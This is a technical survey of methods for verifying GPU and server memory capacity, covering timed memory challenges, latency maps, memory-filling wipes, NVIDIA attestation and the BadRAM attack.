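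The space left on the chip suggests a figure nearer the top of this range. An 80 GB chip holding a 60 GB fill has room for about 19,000 working areas of 1 MiB. If each copy of Argon2id read 1 MiB of the fill, as much as its working area could hold, the copies would read 20 GB per challenge and the gap would be about 310 milliseconds. This is similar to the measured gap, but that may be a coincidence, because Monfared and colleagues do not report how many copies ran or how many bytes they read.

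The masking stage is also hard to reconcile with the timings. Monfared and colleagues describe masking as a pass over the whole fill, which would take over 900 milliseconds on its own if the fill were in host memory. Either the masking happened outside the timed period or it covered only part of the fill. They say in their discussion of overheads that each challenge hashes a fixed region of the GPU's memory.

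Challenges that all use the same region can't provide evidence about the size of the memory, because an operator can keep that region in HBM and discard everything else. If the nonce instead determines which parts of the fill the GPU reads, the operator has to keep all of it ready, so the challenges could provide that evidence.

As Monfared and colleagues ran it, the test measured where the fill was stored. The main experiment put the whole fill in one of two places, on a chip that always had room for it. Even if the challenges covered the fill perfectly, passing would show only that the chip had at least 60 GB of fast memory. This would rule out a 40 GB chip sold as an 80 GB one, but not a 64 GB chip.

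A capacity test would have to fill almost all the declared memory with data and detect whether a small part of that memory was missing. If a challenge read 23 GB from random addresses and 5 percent of the data were in host memory, the slow reads would add about 18 milliseconds. That delay should be detectable over most networks, but only if the GPU had to wait for the slow reads.

A GPU running thousands of copies of Argon2id can work on some while others wait for data, so the operator's advantage depends on how long an honest answer takes. Reading 23 GB from HBM takes 7 milliseconds, but the hashing may take much longer. If an honest answer took 100 milliseconds, PCIe could deliver 6.4 GB in that time, more than a quarter of the data the challenge needs. The operator might then keep a quarter of the fill in host memory without answering late.

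In many servers, data could also be hidden in the memory of another GPU, which can be read faster than host memory because the GPUs are connected by NVLink. On the H100, NVLink carries 900 GB/s in total, or 450 GB/s each way. The table shows how long reading the data would take at these speeds.

| Location of the fill | Speed | Reading 60 GB | Reading 23 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 3,350 GB/s | 18 ms | 7 ms |
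| Another GPU, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 133 ms | 51 ms |
| Host memory, over PCIe | 64 GB/s | 938 ms | 359 ms |

If the fill were on a neighbouring GPU, the gap would shrink from about 350 milliseconds to 44. Monfared and colleagues mention NVLink, but their cold measurements used PCIe. Host memory can have an equally fast link. According to NVIDIA, the link between the H100 and the NVIDIA CPU in Grace Hopper also runs at 900 GB/s. A deadline based on PCIe measurements could therefore be far too long on such a machine.

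### Identifying the chip instead

A verifier that could identify a chip's model might be able to look up the chip's memory capacity. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the model through rounding errors. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 100 million before adding the 1 gives 1.

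Different GPU models add up long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly but repeatably. In the proposal, the GPU runs a fixed series of neural-network layers on a fixed input, divided into batches in several ways. It hashes the resulting differences into an identifier, which it uses as the key for a mask over the fill. A different GPU model should get a different identifier and therefore the wrong answer.

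Monfared and colleagues do not consider this a secure way to tie the answer to the chip. Since the calculation and its input are fixed, an operator who had a GPU of the right model for a few minutes could save the identifier and use it on another chip. GPUs of the same model also produce the same identifier, so it cannot show which GPU produced the answer.

#### Maps of memory delays

Another approach is to measure how long each of a GPU's cores takes to reach different parts of memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) develops this approach for customers who rent a GPU and want to check that they got the model they paid for. The customer only needs permission to run ordinary GPU programs.

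The program places one group of threads on each core and lets the cores take turns, so that they do not slow each other down. Each core makes a chain of memory reads, each depending on the one before, and counts the clock cycles they take. This produces a table of delays with a row for each core and a column for each memory location. The program summarises the measurements and combines hashes of the summary, the code and the settings into a certificate. Another party can check the certificate without a GPU.

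To identify the model, Alpay and Alpay fill most of the HBM with a buffer and time reads at 64 evenly spaced places, bypassing the caches. They then look for groups of cores with similar delays. The results differed between three generations of data-centre GPU:

| GPU | Cores | Groups found | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | none | none |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
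| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 cycles |

On the B200, the two groups correspond to the two pieces of silicon in the package. A core reaches memory on its own side in about 278 cycles and memory on the other side in about 308. The H200 is a single piece of silicon, but its L2 cache has two halves, so its extra delay is almost the same as the B200's. The clearest difference between the two GPUs is the number of cores.

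These patterns are very stable. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, under full load for six hours and mapped its delays 358 times. The delay for a typical core varied by 0.09 cycles, and the average over all cores drifted by 0.03 cycles. The 30-cycle difference on the B200 is more than 300 times as large as either.

However, Alpay and Alpay tested only five rented GPUs, each a different model, so their data cannot show how much the pattern varies between two B200s or two H200s. They also tested whether the maps could distinguish individual chips by comparing the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. A simple classifier assigned all 358 core profiles to the right card, but the cards are different products with different numbers of cores. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that timing can distinguish two chips of the same model.

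#### Why the model does not settle the capacity

Even if a test identified the chip perfectly, its memory capacity could remain unknown. NVIDIA's A100 data sheet lists 40 GB and 80 GB versions with identical arithmetic speeds, including 312 TFLOP/s for the 16-bit calculations common in AI. Since the processor is the same, the rounding errors would probably be the same too. Besides the 80 GB and 96 GB versions, the H100 also came as the H100 NVL, which NVIDIA's H100 page describes as a linked pair of cards with 188 GB in total, or 94 GB each.

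Measuring memory bandwidth could help distinguish the 40 GB A100 from the 80 GB versions. The 40 GB version reads at 1,555 GB/s and the 80 GB versions at 1,935 or 2,039 GB/s, depending on the form factor. A 40 GB card cannot reach the higher speeds, so a bandwidth test could expose an operator who declared it as an 80 GB card. The test would not expose an operator who declared an 80 GB card as a 40 GB card, because the operator can always run the faster card more slowly. It would also fail for any product whose versions differ in capacity but not in memory speed.

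Delay is even less useful. Alpay and Alpay measured an average delay of about 350.5 cycles on the RTX PRO 6000 whether their program had allocated 80 GiB or 90 GiB. They reasonably cite this as evidence that the map reflects the chip and not the workload. But a delay that does not change with the amount of data cannot be used to determine how much data would fit.

The size of the allocation in HBM did not affect the read delay in these runs because each core repeatedly read locations that were already in the L2 cache. Even when a read does go to HBM, the hardware selects the location directly from its address without searching through the others, so adding more locations need not make any of them slower to reach. The delay changes sharply only when the data no longer fits and some of it moves to host memory, so the verifier has to fill the memory to find its limit.

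Alpay and Alpay's test for the model comes closer to doing this, because its buffer takes up most of the HBM. If a contiguous part of the buffer were in host memory, reads there would take far longer than 300 cycles. With 64 evenly spaced reads, any such part larger than one sixty-fourth of the buffer would contain at least one of them. On the B200, which reports 178 GiB, one sixty-fourth of the buffer is less than 3 GiB.

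But the operator controls how a program's memory addresses map to physical memory, and the test never checks that the rest of the buffer exists. The operator could supply real memory only for the pages that contain the 64 locations, which takes 128 MiB at 2 MiB per page. To prevent this, the verifier would have to fill the buffer with incompressible data and choose the locations afterwards, as in the cryptographic protocols.

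### Timed checksums

Timed checksums of a device's memory, such as SWATT, are an older method for showing that nobody has altered its software. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to the 40 GB A100.

In SAGE, the verifier is a program that runs on the same computer as the GPU, in an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor meant to be secure even against the computer's administrator. The enclave sends the GPU a checksum program and a set of random numbers, then times the reply. The GPU reads the program's own code in an unpredictable order and combines it into the checksum. If an attacker has changed the program, the extra steps needed to conceal the change should make the reply late.

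The timing test works only if the honest program leaves the GPU no spare time. NVIDIA does not document the A100's native instructions in detail, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out much of the instruction format themselves and write the critical code by hand. Their code reached 99 percent of the GPU's peak performance and ran about 230 percent faster than a version made with NVIDIA's own tools. If they had relied on those tools, an attacker could have written the faster version and used the time saved.

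The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds, and estimate that about 0.5 percent of honest runs would exceed it. They then inserted a single do-nothing instruction into a loop that runs 100,000 times. This increased the average time to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold.

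SAGE checks only 524,288 bytes, about one part in 76,000 of the card's memory. An A100 with 80 GB, or a hypothetical one with 1 GB, could also pass. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the verifier already knows the GPU's model, number of cores, clock speed and memory architecture. This is reasonable for protecting the machine's owner from remote attackers who can change software but not hardware. A capacity check cannot take the hardware as known, because its purpose is to test the owner's claims about it.

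A timing test can also be fooled by having another GPU do the work. Ivanov and colleagues suggest checking the GPUs in a computer from most to least powerful, with runs short enough for the network delay to expose outside help. In the half-second runs they report, an answer could be 2.3 milliseconds late and still pass, which is much longer than a round trip to a nearby server. A slightly faster GPU there could calculate the answer and return it in time.

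#### A test of every word

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* covers much more of a device's memory, though on a small single-board computer and not a GPU. Its main test fills the processor's 192 KB of fast on-chip memory with known data, then computes a polynomial in which every eight-byte word affects the answer. Ignoring the random masking of the words, a memory containing 2, 5 and 3 gives

2 + 5x + 3x² = 2 + x(5 + 3x),

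where x is a random number chosen by the verifier. The device works outwards from the innermost bracket, so it needs the result of each step before it can begin the next. If x is 10, it calculates 3 × 10 + 5 = 35 and then 35 × 10 + 2 = 352. The real test does this with remainders after division by a large prime, and visits the words in a random order.

An attacker who wants to keep even one word of malware in the on-chip memory has to store the displaced word somewhere slower and fetch it back on each pass. An honest run of 500 passes took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.19 milliseconds. Fetching one word per pass from the board's ordinary DRAM added about 4 milliseconds. The fastest alternative the researchers could find, a region of memory used for communicating with other devices, added only 1 millisecond.

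One word is about 0.004 percent of the on-chip memory, so the test detected a far smaller shortfall than any of the GPU experiments tested. Three statistical methods separated the honest and dishonest runs almost perfectly, except that one of them wrongly flagged 9 percent of honest runs. But the researchers ran each case only 50 times and used the same runs to set and test the thresholds. Even with no errors in 50 runs, the true error rate could still be about 6 percent.

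The evidence for larger memories is weaker. When the researchers extended the test to the board's 4 GB of DRAM and had the attacker use a storage card, the average time rose by 3.6 seconds, from about 1,732 to 1,735. The difference was clear in one statistical test but did not reach the usual 5 percent significance level in the other (p = 0.097).

Applying this method directly to an accelerator would be slow. An 80 GB memory holds ten billion eight-byte words, so one pass would take over an hour if each step had to wait about 374 nanoseconds for a read from HBM. Using 1 KB blocks would reduce this to about half a minute.

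A GPU could finish much sooner by dividing the polynomial into thousands of parts, calculating them in parallel and combining the results. But it could then hide the delay of fetching some parts from host memory by working on others while it waited. The residency test has the same trade-off. A long chain of reads exposes small delays but covers memory slowly, while many short chains cover it quickly but let the GPU hide delays. A verifier might use both, reading the whole fill quickly in parallel and following a few long chains through random parts of it.

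If *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* had tested only the DRAM attack, it might have set its threshold above the 1-millisecond delay of the faster attack and failed to detect it. A GPU test that considers only host memory over PCIe could miss memory accessed over NVLink in the same way.

### Who keeps the time

The four designs place their trust in different things.

| Test | Memory checked | Clock | What the verifier has to trust |
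|---|---|---|---|
| Monfared and colleagues | part or all of a 60 GB fill | the verifier's own computer | the stated memory size and link speeds |
| Alpay and Alpay | selected locations | the GPU's cycle counter | the provider runs the program unaltered |
| Ivanov and colleagues | 0.5 MB | an enclave on the host's processor | Intel's enclave, the GPU's hardware and its firmware |
| *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* | 192 KB, or 4 GB in the slow version | a microcontroller wired to the board | unaltered hardware and a trusted reference board |

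The choice of clock matters most when the verifier suspects the operator. Monfared and colleagues record both the total time and the time inside the GPU, but a verifier who does not trust the machine can rely only on the total. Alpay and Alpay's certificate depends on cycle counts from the machine under test. Its hashes show that nobody changed the summary after the certificate was made, but not that the GPU produced those timings. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the certificate does not prove that the firmware is genuine, and they consider manufacturer-signed attestation stronger where it is available.

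SAGE avoids the network delay by putting the clock close to the GPU, but the clock is then inside the operator's computer. SAGE also relies on SGX, which Monfared and colleagues point out has been broken repeatedly by researchers. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, the verifier has the device in hand and supplies the timer, so the method would suit an on-site inspection much better than a cloud rental. It also requires a fixed clock speed and no interference from other devices that can access memory. An inspector would have trouble confirming either condition on a GPU whose driver and firmware the operator controls.

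Each test also needs a baseline that doesn't come from the operator. Alpay and Alpay's map can show that a customer still has the same GPU as last month, but if the provider supplied a smaller one from the start, the map will still match. To set a deadline, the verifier should time a chip that it has obtained and checked independently. Otherwise the operator can slow the chip down during calibration and restore its normal speed for the real test. Every 10 milliseconds gained this way lets the operator fetch another 0.64 GB from host memory over PCIe, or 4.5 GB from a neighbouring GPU over NVLink.

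## Experiments that fill and check whole machines

A GPU with too little memory can use memory from the host or neighbouring GPUs, so a verifier may want to fill every memory in the machine at once. Amodo Design tried this in 2026 as a way to wipe machines, first on a small single-board computer and then on a server with NVIDIA H200s. A verifier who checks an operator's declared AI work also needs to know that the machines did no other work, and regular wipes would delete any undeclared model or half-finished training run. The researchers wanted a wipe that takes minutes and does not depend on trusting the operator's hardware.

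### A trial on a Raspberry Pi

The first machine was a Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. Ordinary programs use virtual addresses, which the operating system maps to physical memory or to disk. They cannot choose where their data is physically stored, so a program that fills 80 GB of virtual memory shows little about how much physical memory the machine has.

The Linux file /dev/mem gives direct access to physical memory, but most versions of Linux disable it because malware could use it to read or alter the operating system. Even with /dev/mem enabled, Linux kept interfering with the researchers' program, so they built the program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and removed everything else they could, including the display drivers.

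This version filled the whole drive and over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, though slowly. That left at most 5 percent of the memory unfilled, or 7 percent if "2 GB" means 2,048 MB. Amodo Design then sped it up by using several processor cores and instructions that process several values at once. It also saved space by writing each node's number and list of parents in the location reserved for that node's label, which overwrote them when finished.

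### How long one large graph takes

The server had a 32-core AMD processor and H200 NVL GPUs. Amodo Design generated the fill from a seed, using the depth-robust graphs designed by Bursuc and colleagues, so the speed depended on how fast each processor could hash short inputs. After testing functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, the team concluded that BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice for the GPU, because much of its work can run in parallel. On the CPU, Dual-AES-PRF was faster, helped by the processor's built-in instructions for the AES cipher. The team used BLAKE3 for HBM and Dual-AES-PRF for host memory and disks.

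The second choice weakens the security argument. Dual-AES-PRF is a pseudo-random function, which should look random only to someone who does not know the key. But the operator needs the key to compute the labels, and anyone with the key can run AES backwards as well as forwards. Amodo Design considers the function close enough to a random oracle, but the proof by Bursuc and colleagues does not cover this kind of reversal.

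Amodo Design also had to correct its first published results. The fill may contain only labels that are slow to recompute, and the original calculation of the wipe time left out part of this requirement. To produce those labels, the program must compute many others, which the researchers call scaffolding, and then discard them.

The corrected calculation starts with 130 GiB of memory, roughly the capacity of one H200, and labels of 32 bytes:

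130 × 2³⁰ ÷ 32 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁹ usable labels.

With the scaffolding, the program has to compute 9.1 × 10¹² labels, or about 2,084 for each one it keeps. At the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes per second for Dual-AES-PRF, this takes

9.1 × 10¹² ÷ (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

or nearly 62 hours. (Amodo Design gives 61.)

### Splitting the memory into chunks

A single graph over 130 GiB is much more secure than it needs to be. Recomputing a missing label would take billions of hashes, but the 1-millisecond deadline that Amodo Design assumed allows only 40,900, so a γ of 65,536 is enough.

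A graph with this γ produces 65,536 usable labels, which take up 2 MiB. The program can divide 130 GiB into 66,560 chunks of this size and build a separate graph in each. Smaller graphs need less scaffolding, so the work falls from about 2,100 hashes per usable label to 550, according to the formula from Bursuc and colleagues. This would cut the fill from 62 hours to about 16.

The rest of the saving comes from working on many chunks at once. Amodo Design used 32 CPU threads. If each thread reached 40.9 million hashes per second, the fill would take about 31 minutes. On the GPU, Amodo Design used chunks half as large and had several threads work together on each graph.

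Chunking does not make missing data harder to find. If 1 percent of the labels are missing, at least 1 percent of random challenges will still require a long recomputation, however the operator distributes the gaps.

It also saves the verifier a great deal of work, because the verifier computes only the chunks it plans to ask about. Each takes about 36 million hashes, or 0.9 seconds on one thread. For 367 challenges, enough to detect a 1.25 percent shortfall with 99 percent probability, the verifier would need about five and a half minutes on one thread, either beforehand or while the operator fills the memory.

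Amodo Design estimates that filling all the HBM and host memory in a GB200 compute tray, a removable rack unit containing GPUs and the CPUs that serve them, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. It scaled the server results to the tray's memory sizes but did not test a GB200, whose NVIDIA-designed CPU may not hash at the same speed as the server's AMD processor.

### Help from other processors

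The hash count in the proof by Bursuc and colleagues includes every processor, but the budget of 40,900 seems to cover only one thread, because the fill could not otherwise finish in tens of minutes. All 32 threads together could compute about 1.3 million hashes in a millisecond, which is 20 times γ.

The GPU exceeds its limit by even more. Filling the 198.7 GB visible on each GB200 GPU in 43 minutes would take at least 1.2 billion hashes per second, or 1.2 million per millisecond, but Amodo Design set γ for the GPU at 32,768. Taken literally, the proof therefore gives no guarantee for either processor, even if neither gets help from another machine.

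The test is probably more secure than this comparison suggests, because extra processors do not speed up a single path of dependent hashes. At 40.9 million hashes per second, a path of 65,536 hashes takes 1.6 milliseconds, so the answer would miss the deadline. To answer in time, the operator would need a processor that computes each hash in under 15 nanoseconds.

A verifier who wants the proof to apply literally can choose a larger γ. Raising it to about 2.1 million would cover all 32 threads but require 1.7 times as many hashes per label as before. Covering 100 such processors would require a γ of 134 million and 2.8 times as many hashes.

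But each chunk would then occupy 4 GiB, so 130 GiB would hold only about 33 chunks. With hundreds of challenges, the verifier would almost certainly have to compute every chunk, and so lose the saving from chunking. Threads that work on separate chunks may also need more scratch space.

### The same condition on microcontrollers

In 2025, Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven memory-erasure protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the F5529 (25 MHz), the FR5994 (16 MHz) and the CC2652 (48 MHz). A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The table gives the total time for each protocol with its fastest hash function. The last three protocols, by Bursuc and colleagues, used 71 rounds of challenges.

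| Protocol | CC2652, 8 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | F5529, 2 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | 23.2 s | 2.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Karame and Li | 23.3 s | 2.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | 1.9 s | 3.2 s | 10.0 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1.3 s | 5.1 s | 16.7 s |
| Random data, one block per challenge | 29.7 s | 6.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Depth-robust graph | 8.7 s | 13.3 s | 31.1 s |
| Lightweight graph | 7.2 s | 9.3 s | 18.3 s |

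No protocol was fastest on every device. The first two send as much data as the memory holds, which was quick on the devices with a simple Bluetooth module but slow on the CC2652, whose newer Bluetooth software added more overhead to each message. The protocol by Dziembowski and colleagues did well because the memories were so small, but it would be far too slow for 80 GB.

The choice of hash function affected fill time more than the choice of graph did. On the CC2652, filling 8 KB using the depth-robust graph took 60 seconds with Ascon, a hash function meant for small devices, and 2.1 seconds with the chip's built-in SHA-256 hardware. Amodo Design likewise found that the best hash function depended on the processor.

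Gil-Pons and colleagues built their programs to test performance, but their timings show how a slow link can undermine security. On the CC2652, the depth-robust graph needed about 38,000 hashes, which the chip computed in 2.1 seconds. The 71 rounds took most of the remaining 6.6 seconds, or about 93 milliseconds each. The chip could compute 1,700 hashes in that time, and γ for a graph of this size is 256, so a deadline long enough for an honest device to answer would have left a cheating one time to recompute a missing label.

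The slower FR5994 could compute about 44 hashes per round, below its γ of 64. Like the CC2652, accelerators can compute a lot while the verifier waits for a message to arrive, but they have the advantage of enough memory for much larger graphs.

The tests provide little evidence about whether a device can fill all its memory. The programs filled a fixed area, 2 KB of the FR5994's 8 KB of data memory and at most 8 KB of the CC2652's 88 KB, because filling more risked overwriting data they were using. The code also took up a noticeable share of the space on these small devices, with BLAKE3 alone needing 21 to 25 KB.

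For large memories and fast networks, Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend sending random data and challenging single blocks. This method could suit an inspector who brings a server into the data centre, where a 400 Gb/s link could deliver enough data in 4 seconds to fill one 198.7 GB GPU.

### Why everything has to be full at once

Suppose an operator declares two trays with 1,000 GB of memory each, but the second has only 800 GB. If the verifier tests them one after the other, the first tray passes and can then store the 200 GB that doesn't fit in the second. If the verifier fills both at once, the operator has to store 2,000 GB in 1,800 GB of memory. A tenth of the fill is missing, and 44 random challenges would reveal this with 99 percent probability.

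The same shortfall is harder to find in a larger group. Across 18 such trays, it is only 1.1 percent of the total, and the verifier needs 413 challenges. The wrong answers may also come from a tray other than the short one, because the operator can choose which tray's data to leave out.

Amodo Design fills a machine's memory and disks, then queries random locations in both. This is especially important on a GB200, where the CPU and the GPU can each address the other's memory directly, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)*.

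The verifier has to include every machine that could return data before the deadline. A 1-millisecond deadline may be short enough to prevent recomputation but far too long to rule out data fetched from a neighbouring server.

A tighter deadline would help with both. If the verifier's equipment were close enough to enforce a deadline of 10 microseconds, one thread could compute only about 400 hashes in that time, and γ could be 512. Filling would then take a third as many hashes as with a γ of 65,536. But even 10 microseconds would be long enough for another server to answer, so the verifier would still have to fill or disconnect the neighbouring servers.

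### The disk problem

A typical solid-state drive responds in around 100 microseconds, so an operator could keep part of the fill data on an empty disk and still meet a 1-millisecond deadline. The verifier therefore has to fill the disks too, which takes far longer than filling the memory.

Amodo Design tested a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB/s. Drives of this kind write quickly to a small cache but more slowly to the rest of their storage. Filling the drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB/s.

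A GB200 system with 15 TB of storage could therefore take over 24 hours, according to Amodo Design. This estimate is about fifteen times the measured time, as if the system wrote to fifteen such drives one after another. If the 15 TB were on four drives and the system wrote to all of them at once, it would take about 6 hours at the same speed per drive. Newer drives are advertised at 8,500 to 14,000 MB/s, and one that could sustain this speed would write 15 TB in 18 to 29 minutes.

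Hashing might then become the bottleneck. With a γ of 65,536, keeping up with one drive at 160 MiB/s takes 2.9 billion hashes per second, more than twice what 32 threads could compute at the measured rate. Amodo Design plans to test parallel writing and may use the GPU to generate the disk data.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory filled on the Raspberry Pi | over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | measured |
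| Dual-AES-PRF speed | 40.9 million hashes per second | measured |
| Filling 130 GiB with one graph | about 62 hours | calculated from the measured speed |
| Filling a 1 TB drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | measured |
| Filling a GB200 tray without disks | 43 minutes | scaled from the H200 server |
| Filling a GB200 system with disks | over 24 hours | scaled from one drive |
| Memory that cannot be filled | under 1 GiB | expected with a minimal Linux system |

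Data centres could avoid most of the delay by keeping disks outside the racks. After a wipe, the operator would reload approved model weights from this separate store, and the time would fall to roughly the 43 minutes estimated for memory alone. The verifier would have to disconnect the store until the challenges are over, because a disk in the next room can also respond within a millisecond.

For a wipe, the operator might skip the fill and briefly cut the power, since HBM and host memory lose their contents without it. The verifier would have to make sure the power stayed off long enough, because memory chips can retain data for a short time. A power cut would not help check capacity, because a 40 GB chip and an 80 GB chip would both end up empty.

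### What stays unfilled

The filling program cannot overwrite the operating system, itself or its scratch space. Amodo Design hopes to leave less than 1 GiB unfilled in total, but still has to work out how to include the GPU drivers without taking up much more memory.

Flash drives also contain spare storage for replacing worn-out cells, which the computer cannot normally address. An operator who rewrote the drive's firmware might be able to use it. Cankaya lists this spare storage as an open question for memory wipes. It matters for capacity checks too, because it could hold data that doesn't fit in the accelerator's memory.

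The unfilled memory and the number of challenges together determine how precise the result can be. If C is the declared capacity, u is the part left unfilled, and δ is the smallest missing fraction that the challenges are likely to detect, a pass is good evidence of at least

(C − u) × (1 − δ).

Suppose an accelerator declares 80 GB and 1 GiB of it (1.07 GB) stays unfilled. With 367 challenges, δ is 1.25 percent and a pass supports a capacity of at least 77.9 GB. The 71 rounds that Gil-Pons and colleagues used are enough for about 90 percent of the fill, so a pass supports at least 71 GB. Either result would rule out a 64 GB chip, assuming that no other memory helped. More challenges would reduce δ but could not confirm the unfilled gigabyte.

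### When the capacity is the unknown

Amodo Design designed its wipe for machines of known capacity. A verifier who doesn't know the capacity can still use a pass to set a minimum for the combined capacity of all memory and storage that could respond before the deadline.

Passing the test does not establish a separate minimum for the accelerator's own memory, because the GPU can copy its finished labels to host memory. To establish one, the verifier would have to combine the fill with a residency test like the one by Monfared and colleagues.

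Chunking lets the verifier search for the memory limit directly. Because each chunk is independent, the verifier can start with a small fill and add chunks without regenerating the existing ones, until the machine can no longer respond. A tenant could use this on a rented machine whose true capacity is in doubt, since the provider would want the figure to be as high as possible. The search would have to stop slightly below the limit to leave room for the operating system.

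None of these experiments tried the method on a machine with less memory than its operator declared. Amodo Design measured how quickly machines could be filled but had not yet published calculations for the challenge phase, so the 1-millisecond deadline remains an assumption. Researchers could test the method directly by removing some memory modules from a server of known capacity and running another program that occupies part of each GPU's HBM. They would then declare the original capacity and record how often the challenges exposed the shortfall.

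## Evidence from attestation, GPU rental markets and physical inspection

Filling a machine's memory interrupts its work and can establish only a minimum capacity. Signed statements from the hardware, the manufacturer's sales records and the chips themselves may provide evidence without a fill, and some of this evidence can also establish a maximum.

### How a GPU identifies itself

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation for confidential computing, which lets customers process private data on a cloud provider's machine without trusting the provider. Before sending any data, the customer's software checks that the GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. NVIDIA has published few details, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for the H100 from patents, presentations and experiments with the open-source part of the driver.

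The process starts in the factory, where NVIDIA gives each chip a unique secret key and signs a certificate for it. When the GPU starts up, permanent code on the chip loads the firmware, checks that it is authentic and measures certain fuses, which are settings fixed during manufacturing. The GPU uses these measurements to derive another key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device key. A verifier then goes through three steps:

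1. It collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Some of them come from the driver, which could be compromised, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It sends a nonce and requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and identifies the firmware and driver versions.
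3. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. If any hash doesn't match, the GPU is not in an expected state.

All of this needs only software and does not require filling the memory, but the verifier has to trust NVIDIA's keys, reference values and list of revoked certificates.

### Whether the report covers memory size

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the statements that its verification software outputs after these checks. Version 3.0 has six about the overall result and 31 about each GPU. They cover the certificates and signatures, the firmware and driver versions, the hardware model, a unique identifier and whether debugging is on. No statement in this version or the two older ones gives the memory size.

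Intel offers a service that attests its own processors together with NVIDIA GPUs. Intel's sample results (2026) contain the same kind of information about each GPU, again without a memory figure. The service forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for verification, so it is not an independent check on the GPU. Intel can use a local verifier instead, but that verifier still relies on NVIDIA's reference values and certificate records.

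A verifier would therefore have to infer the capacity from the model field, which is too general for this. In lripoll96's *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a user's 2026 bug report, the model field for an 80 GB H100 is "GH100 A01 GSP BROM". GH100 is the processor design used in both the H100 and the H200, so cards with 80, 94, 96 and 141 GB could all have the same model name.

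The firmware version might narrow down the memory capacity, since the firmware has to suit the memory on the card. The unique identifier could be more useful, because NVIDIA presumably knows how much memory it attached to each chip. In both cases, the verifier would need NVIDIA to provide the records that link the signed information to a capacity.

The hashes do depend on the memory in at least one way. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty HBM channels, which changes the measurements in the report, according to an NVIDIA advisory. With some older drivers, repaired GPUs could fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with them. Newer versions accept the change, so a GPU can pass whether or not all its channels work.

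NVIDIA could make these hashes more informative by publishing separate reference values for each memory configuration. If the measured settings determined the capacity, a match would amount to a signed statement of memory size. Outsiders cannot easily tell what each hash covers, because the reference files label the measurements only by number. The user who posted the bug report asked what measurement 9 was, after it made an H100 fail attestation following a reboot. A full stop and restart fixed the problem each time. This is one user's experience, but it suggests that attestation can produce false alarms too.

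#### What the driver can still change

Attestation also may not detect changes to the software that reports a GPU's memory. In the developer-forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its fuses and firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

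An operator could therefore pair a genuine GPU that passes every check with a driver that reports the wrong capacity. To prevent this, the verifier would also need evidence about the host's software, for example from attestation of the CPU and the virtual machine running the driver.

A valid signature also doesn't show where the GPU is. An operator could forward the verifier's request to a genuine GPU in another building and return its report. The verifier could make this more expensive by requiring a report with a different identifier for each declared GPU, since the operator would then need access to as many genuine GPUs as it had declared. The reports still wouldn't show that those GPUs were doing the declared work.

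### Attacks on memory reporting and attestation

In 2024, researchers from Belgium, Germany and the UK disclosed BadRAM, an attack on the host memory of servers with AMD processors. Memory modules carry a record of their specifications, which the computer reads when it starts. AMD's security bulletin *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* confirms that an attacker may be able to change this record so that a module appears larger than it is. The processor then has addresses for memory that does not exist, and two addresses can lead to the same physical location. According to the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes*, the researchers needed only cheap, off-the-shelf equipment.

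BadRAM was a way to bypass the protection of confidential virtual machines, not to sell small modules as large ones, and it affected host memory rather than the HBM inside an accelerator's package. But it shows that even the processor can have the wrong figure for its memory when no one has altered the operating system or the driver.

A memory challenge should detect this kind of lie. Suppose a 32 GB module appears to have 64 GB, so that each physical location has two addresses. If the operator writes 64 GB of incompressible fill to it, the second half overwrites the first. Seven random challenges would then reveal the missing half with 99 percent probability if the operator had no other memory to store it in.

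AMD released a firmware update that also checks for duplicate addresses, and added a bit to the processor's attestation report to confirm that the check has finished since the last reset and found none. AMD lists the update for its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors and recommends memory modules with locked specifications. The bit provides signed evidence against one way of exaggerating a server's memory, but it does not show how much memory the server has. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has no equivalent for HBM.

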